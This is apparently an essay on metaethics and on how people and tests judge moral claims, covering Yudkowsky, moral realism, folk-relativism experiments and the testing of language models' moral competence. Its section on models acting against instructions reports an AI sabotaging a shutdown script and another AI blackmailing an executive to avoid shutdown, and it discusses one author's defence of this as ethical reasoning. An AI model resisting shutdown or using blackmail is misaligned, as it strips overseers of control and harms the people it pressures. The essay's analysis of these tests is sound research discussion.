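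The computation that determines whether an action is right has a definite result, even though no physical label on the action marks it as right. Yudkowsky compares this to the remainder when we divide a number of objects by five. A group of 17 has remainder 2, even though nothing attached to the objects records it. Because "right" names this particular computation, a pill that makes someone want to murder doesn't change what is right, just as a pill that makes someone miscount doesn't change the remainder.

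Moore's "open question" argument is a natural objection. If "good" meant "approved by this computation", then asking whether what it approves is really good should be as pointless as asking whether 4 equals 4, but the question seems sensible. Yudkowsky replies that "good" and the description of the computation refer to the same thing, but nobody can write out the full computation and see that they match. Arbital similarly allows that seeing that they are identical may take a long time and many arguments.

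A more serious objection is that different people's minds might compute different functions. They would then mean different things by "right", and wouldn't actually be disagreeing, just as someone who says it is warm in Miami doesn't disagree with someone who says it isn't warm in Anchorage. Yudkowsky replies that people's minds are similar enough that we can hope their functions largely agree. If so, when two people argue about what the owner should do, each is estimating what both would conclude if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. That hope is plausible for many disputes, but it is an empirical claim about people that the definition of "right" doesn't guarantee.

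If enough facts and arguments would turn the owner against killing, he may therefore be mistaken about the result of his own computation. If nothing would, Yudkowsky's view still lets us say that it is wrong for him to drown the miners. But the owner need not be mistaken about what we mean by "right". Arbital similarly describes a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that cares only about making paperclips, as following a different goal rather than disagreeing with us about what is right. Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind.

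### Facts independent of attitudes

Moral realists hold that some claims about what people should do are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, two people who disagree about what the owner should do are disagreeing about a fact, and at most one is right. The owner could be mistaken even if his preferences were consistent, stayed the same after unlimited reflection, and were shared by everyone.

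Realists have to explain how we could know such facts. Street's argument from natural selection is one version of this challenge. Arbital gives another, aimed at the idea that rightness is an irreducible property, like a tiny tag on events. Our brains would have no way of perceiving such tags, and it isn't clear why we should care about them.

Some realists answer that moral properties are part of the natural world and have effects. If injustice can help cause a revolt, we can learn about injustice from its consequences, as we do with drought. An opponent can reply that people's suffering and their belief that they were wronged explain the revolt equally well. Realists can also point out that we accept truths of mathematics without perceiving numbers. This seems a fair reply to the demand that we perceive moral properties, but we also need a reason to think our moral beliefs are as reliable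 as our arithmetic.

Even if the owner learned the moral facts, he might still wonder what to do. In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg (2023) denies that when we deliberate, we are asking what we ought to do all things considered. He combines the view that ethical claims can be true with part of the view that practical judgments express something other than belief. On an account like this, the owner could accept that he should block neither shaft and still not have settled what to do.

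### What counts as a machine's moral judgment

Engineers who want a machine to make moral judgments must take a position on some of these disputes. Frank and Klincewicz say that if realism is true, the most ambitious goal is a machine that, like a microscope, detects moral facts people have missed. It might detect effects of moral properties that we overlook, or lack human biases such as caring less about each victim as the number of victims grows. But if it directed the planner to do something surprising, we could check its answer only against our other moral judgments and principles. We would then have to decide whether to trust the machine over our own reflection.

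A machine can simulate how people make moral judgments even if there are no moral facts to detect. Frank and Klincewicz compare this to a weather model, which takes in conditions and predicts the result. A moral realist could build such a simulator too, since it copies human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks moral facts. But to claim that the simulator itself makes moral judgments, we need to know what kind of mental state a moral judgment is.

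Cognitivists think a moral judgment is a belief, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think it is more like a desire or an emotion, so a machine would need a state that plays that role to make moral judgments. In a separate dispute, internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, even if other motivations are stronger. Externalists think a person can make that judgment without having any motivation to avoid the act.

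Psychopaths are the standard test of whether someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it. Many can tell right from wrong about as well as other people but feel little or no motivation to act accordingly. Externalists say that these psychopaths make moral judgments, while internalists say that they only repeat what other people call wrong. Similarly, if a paperclip maximizer learned to predict our moral verdicts perfectly, an externalist could accept its verdicts as moral judgments, but an internalist would deny that it had made any.

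Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the easiest machine to build would assume antirealism, cognitivism and externalism. It would produce moral sentences without having to detect moral facts or be motivated by its own moral judgments. They find this combination closest to fictionalism, the view that moral claims are systematically mistaken but useful enough to keep making. They acknowledge that a theory of morality isn't true just because a machine based on it is easy to build.

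They were writing in 2016 and had symbol-manipulating programs in mind. Language models now produce moral verdicts easily, so motivation is the harder test. Zhou and Ackerman's essay competitions suggest a way to run it. The models wrote weaker entries for harmful causes, which an internalist could treat as slight evidence of motivation, unless the weakness came from a trained reluctance that doesn't depend on the model's judgments. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could change a model's verdict about an act without changing the act or its description, and see whether the model's effort also changes.

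## How people and tests assess an agent's "should" claims

Philosophers who disagree about what "should" means often share the assumption that when one person calls an act wrong and another calls it permissible, most people think at least one of them is mistaken. Early experiments supported this. Nichols asked people about John, who thinks it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and Fred, who thinks it isn't. About 78% said one was right and the other wrong. Goodwin and Darley told people that someone else had rejected their moral views, and 70% said the other person was surely mistaken. When Wainryb and colleagues asked children about a similar disagreement, every five-year-old and seven-year-old thought only one side could be right.

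### Judges from further away

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues argued in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that these answers depend on who is disagreeing. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, one of them is wrong, but an American and an Australian can both be right. People might think about morality the same way, but show it only when asked about a moral judgment made by someone very unlike them.

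Researchers told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Dylan, who stabs a passer-by to test an expensive new knife, and about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In each case, a classmate judges the act wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. For one group, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For another, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the third, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

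Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The same questions produced a similar but weaker pattern among 151 students in Singapore. Responses at Baruch varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points in every group. Many students still thought that either the classmate or the Pentar had to be wrong.

Further studies tested simple explanations. People often drop a difference they regard as a bias once they see the cases side by side, but 61 students who saw all three judges still answered differently for each. Making the killer and the stabber Algerian instead of American had no overall effect, so the judge's identity mattered more than the agent's. Students also didn't think a Mamilon could be right about everything. Their agreement that someone must be wrong averaged 5.5 when he believed something absurd, such as that Napoleon flew into battle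 in a helicopter, and 3.3 when he approved of acts such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday.

The last study checked whether students were only excusing the Mamilon for reasoning sensibly from poor evidence. Students mostly denied that one side of a moral disagreement had to be incorrect (2.9), but leaned towards agreeing that one side must lack good reason for its belief (4.4). For factual disagreements the pattern reversed, with 4.7 for being incorrect and 3.0 for lacking good reason. This suggests that they were distinguishing truth from justification. But it is odd to think that a belief may well be correct while doubting that there is good reason to hold it, so some students may have understood the questions differently from the researchers.

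### Disagreement without error

In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe asked whether two people disagree if both of their moral judgments can be right. Their first experiment, with 248 people, used a scenario in which someone says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, who is listening in, says "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some participants rated whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "no". The second experiment, with 521 people, replaced the question about saying "no" with a question about whether the two speakers disagree.

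| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 7) | Same culture | Amazonian tribe | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One must be wrong (Sarkissian and colleagues) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| One must be incorrect (Khoo and Knobe, first experiment) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Saying "no" was appropriate (first experiment) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| One must be incorrect (second experiment) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| The speakers disagree (second experiment) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

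Participants were much more willing to say that Jim and a Pentar disagreed than that either was incorrect. In a third experiment, with 299 people, this gap disappeared when the Pentar's claim was about Napoleon's helicopter.

Khoo and Knobe explain the gap by separating the content of a claim from what a speaker does by making it. If Cody suggests getting a coffee and Sally answers "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, though neither has asserted anything true or false. On their account, a speaker who makes a claim proposes a change to what everyone in the conversation accepts. Two speakers disagree if no consistent set of shared assumptions could include both changes. Jim's claim may be true by his culture's norms, and the Pentar's claim may be true by its own culture's norms. But Jim is also proposing that people live by norms that forbid stabbing strangers, and the Pentar is opposing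 that proposal.

This result fits contextualism, and it resembles what Björnsson and Finlay say about our disagreement with Huckleberry Finn. It counts against the view that "wrong" has the same descriptive content no matter who uses it. If having the same content were part of the word's meaning, anyone who knew English should see at once that Jim and the Pentar can't both be correct. The result is also awkward for relativists who think truth depends on the assessor. A participant who condemns stabbing and judges both claims by her own standards ought to call the Pentar's claim false. To avoid this prediction, relativists have to suppose that she sets her own standards aside.

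None of this evidence refutes moral realism. Khoo and Knobe give the example of two people in different places, one of whom says that the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second while the other denies it. Someone who understands the word "here" perfectly but doesn't know the physics could think both might be right. Similarly, the participants in Khoo and Knobe's study could understand the word "wrong" and have false beliefs about morality.

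### What participants thought they were being asked

The original finding has been replicated. Cova, Strickland and colleagues repeated 40 studies for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* and reproduced about 70% of the results. *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this finding among the successes. The effect could still have a different cause from the one its discoverers proposed.

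Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants assumed the distant judge had a different act in mind. A Mamilon who hears that Dylan stabbed someone might picture a ritual the victim had agreed to, or the punishment of a criminal. He could be right that this act is permissible, while the classmate is right that an unprovoked stabbing is not. The researchers repeated the design with 615 American adults and added questions about how the second judge understood what had happened. The answers supported their suspicion. When they changed the design to address possible misunderstandings, participants again answered "only one is correct" at high rates, even with an alien judge. They conclude that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust.

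The objection also applies to Khoo and Knobe, who used the same stabbing example. If the Pentar has misunderstood what Dylan did, Jim is right to say "no" to correct the misunderstanding, and both may still be correct about the acts they have in mind. That would produce the gap in the table without a special theory of moral words. Their comparison with Napoleon doesn't rule this out, because a claim about a helicopter leaves little room for such a misunderstanding.

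Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, think the problem is more basic, because most people have never encountered the distinctions that the questions depend on. Somebody who says that right and wrong vary between cultures may mean only that a gesture is insulting in one country and harmless in another, which is compatible with a universal rule against insulting people. Bush and Moss reread 100 of the explanations that Goodwin and Darley's participants had given for why another person might disagree with them. Only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44% attributed it to something else, such as the other person imagining that the gunman in the example was protecting people from a threat, and the rest were unclear. Goodwin and Darley had excluded only 7 of 102 responses for this reason. One author recoded the explanations,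 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but even a much smaller share of misreadings would matter.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to solve the problem by teaching people the distinctions first. Participants read explanations, took comprehension checks and spent an average of 45 minutes on the survey. The researchers dropped 55 of the 172 people for problems such as failed attention checks or rushed answers. Many of the remaining 117 made mistakes in the comprehension exercises but corrected most of them on a second try. In 77% of their answers about morality in general and 89% of those about particular cases, the remaining participants rejected moral facts that hold regardless of what people think. The most common alternatives were that the person's culture determines what is right (36% in general, 24% in particular cases) and that each individual does (25%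 and 42%).

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the tasks offered four anti-realist answers and two realist ones. Someone picking at random would give an anti-realist answer 67% of the time. In the task that asked participants to choose between six theories of morality, 68% gave an anti-realist answer. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance, but reply that they screened out careless answers and that their disagreement questions gave sensible results for science and for matters of taste. Other tasks also had results further from chance. However, the long lesson in metaethics may have created some of the opinions that participants reported.

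People may also have social reasons for their answers. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that saying "both could be right" is a way to show tolerance of disagreement. In their experiments, people rated relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists, but saw objectivists as more serious about morality. These ratings depended on whether the person being rated shared the participant's opinion on the issue. When the researchers asked participants to impress someone with their answers, the answers depended on whether that person agreed with them. But only telling participants that someone would evaluate them had no effect, so it isn't clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory.

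Together, the experiments support contextualism less than the first results suggested. People seem to treat whether two sides disagree and whether one of them must be incorrect as separate questions, but this is compatible with almost any theory of "should", as long as people think the two sides might be talking about different things.

### Good advice and good reasons

Language models now give moral advice, and people can rate it without settling any of these disputes. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

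Someone can admire advice without following it. To measure deference, researchers would have to record what people intended to do, show them the advice, and see who changed their minds. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer a model's letter about the flood to an ethicist's, but only 5 change their plans after reading it. Researchers would judge the letter's quality by the 60 preferences and its authority by the 5 changed plans. To measure the effect of the source, they could show other residents the same letter under the ethicist's name. Tone may also affect ratings. Moss and colleagues found that people see relativists as having better moral character, so a model that politely says both sides have a point could score well on morality whether or not it has helped anyone decide.

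An agent can give correct advice for the wrong reasons. In a 2026 proposal for evaluating moral competence in language models, Haas and colleagues distinguish competence from giving the right moral answers. Competence requires that the answers depend on morally relevant considerations. A model that has seen thousands of discussions of a familiar dilemma may just repeat the usual verdict.

To tell the difference, researchers can change one detail at a time. Suppose the planner has one bus and two hours before the flood. The 30 residents of the nursing home can't walk, and the 30 residents of Mill Street can reach high ground on foot. Here are three models that all send the bus to the nursing home:

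| Version of the case | Follows who is in danger | Follows "nursing homes first" | Picks whichever is listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nursing home listed first | Home | Home | Home |
| Mill Street listed first | Home | Home | Street |
| Nursing home is safely above the flood, and Mill Street's only way out has collapsed | Street | Home | Home |

The answer should stay the same in the second version, which changes something irrelevant, but not in the third, which changes who will drown without the bus. All three models would get full marks on a test with only the original case. A test that only reworded the case would reveal the third model's failure but not the second's, and a model that never changed its answer would look perfectly reliable.

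Testers need many such sets, because a model could learn that collapsed bridges tend to reverse the answer. They also have to decide in advance which details are relevant, which is a moral judgment. Most of us would expect a competent model to give the same answer whether the residents of Mill Street were tenants or homeowners. The official who counts only homeowners' losses would expect the answer to change, and would fail a model that kept it the same.

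The experiments on people have the same structure. One changed the killer's nationality, a detail that may be irrelevant. Sousa and colleagues later varied how unjust an act seemed to see whether judgments of objective wrongness changed too. In both kinds of experiment, comparing answers when one thing changes is much more informative than looking at the answer to a single question.

### When a model acts against instructions

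A model's answers about the bus may also differ from what it does when it controls the bus, just as a model's fitted utilities may not predict its effort. Researchers can check this without asking for a moral opinion by giving the model the dispatcher's job, mentioning the collapsed bridge in a routine report, and seeing where it sends the bus.

An agent's actions still need interpreting. *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (Boland, 2025) discusses two safety tests in which models acted against the wishes of the people in charge. In one, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 some basic maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down when it asked for another problem. In 7 of 100 runs, the model interfered with the shutdown, for instance by altering the shutdown script. In the other, Anthropic gave its Claude model access to a fictional company's email and the goal of promoting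 American industrial competitiveness. The model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair.

Boland interprets these as early signs of ethical reasoning. Claude wrote in its reasoning that accepting the shutdown would respect the chain of authority but also fail its mission and harm American interests. Boland takes this as evidence that the model saw a moral conflict and chose what it considered the higher duty.

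Researchers could test that interpretation by keeping the threat of shutdown but replacing the mission with something trivial, such as sorting invoices. If the model still resorted to blackmail, concern for the national interest probably wasn't the cause. The test of o3 was close to this. Nothing of moral importance depended on a few maths problems, and o3 sometimes resisted shutdown anyway, so Boland's explanation seems weak for o3. It remains possible for Claude, but a written list of considerations is not enough to establish it.

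Boland makes a broader and more persuasive complaint that safety tests mostly check whether a model obeys and avoids harm, and rarely include a case in which obeying would be wrong or every option harms someone. The Nuremberg tribunal held that following orders doesn't excuse a person who had a moral choice, and a test that rewards only obedience can't identify a model that would refuse a wrongful order for good reasons. Boland suggests that developers avoid these cases partly because obedience is easier to measure and partly because they would have to say publicly when disobedience is right. Boland recommends adapting the ethical standards of human professions to train and assess models.

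### How far to defer

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of the model's broader ethical judgment, though the model may decline to take part in something it finds wrong. Under the constitution, Claude may reach unconventional moral conclusions in discussion, but it should keep a very strong default of behaving conventionally. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values that most people share, it should treat that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

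This is a sensible precaution against clever arguments for terrible acts, but an assessor who accepts only the conclusions she already holds can't learn anything from the agent about what to value. In a society that accepted slavery, a model following this rule would have had to distrust its reasons for opposing slavery. An assessor who accepts surprising conclusions needs some reason to trust the agent other than agreeing with it.

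We can see how much depends on that trust with some numbers. Suppose the planner is 95% sure that the nursing home should come before Mill Street, and an adviser tells her the opposite. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the probability that it is right here is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%

She should become much less confident but still keep her view. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 84% and she should change her mind.

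She can't easily find out which adviser she has. If she judges its accuracy by comparing its answers with her own, she is measuring agreement. An adviser that copied her opinions would score 100% and never correct her, while a wiser one would lose a mark every time it was right and she was wrong. The machine for detecting moral facts that Frank and Klincewicz imagined would be hard to test for the same reason. We can test an ordinary microscope by first looking at things whose size we already know.

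She has a few partial substitutes. Much practical advice depends on facts, so she can check whether the adviser was right about which streets would flood. She can use matched cases to test whether its verdicts depend on things she considers relevant, even when she disagrees with the verdicts. She can also ask for its reasons. If it says that the nursing home has a dry upper floor, she can go and look instead of taking its word for it. These checks work well when the adviser has noticed a fact she missed or a conflict among her principles. They help much less when it has the same facts and principles as she does but weighs them differently.

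In that case, it seems reasonable for her to investigate the adviser's opinion before acting on it. She could look at more cases, ask people the decision would hurt, and put the question to advisers with different training. But with two hours until the flood, she may not have time, and if the adviser is right, her caution will harm the people on Mill Street.
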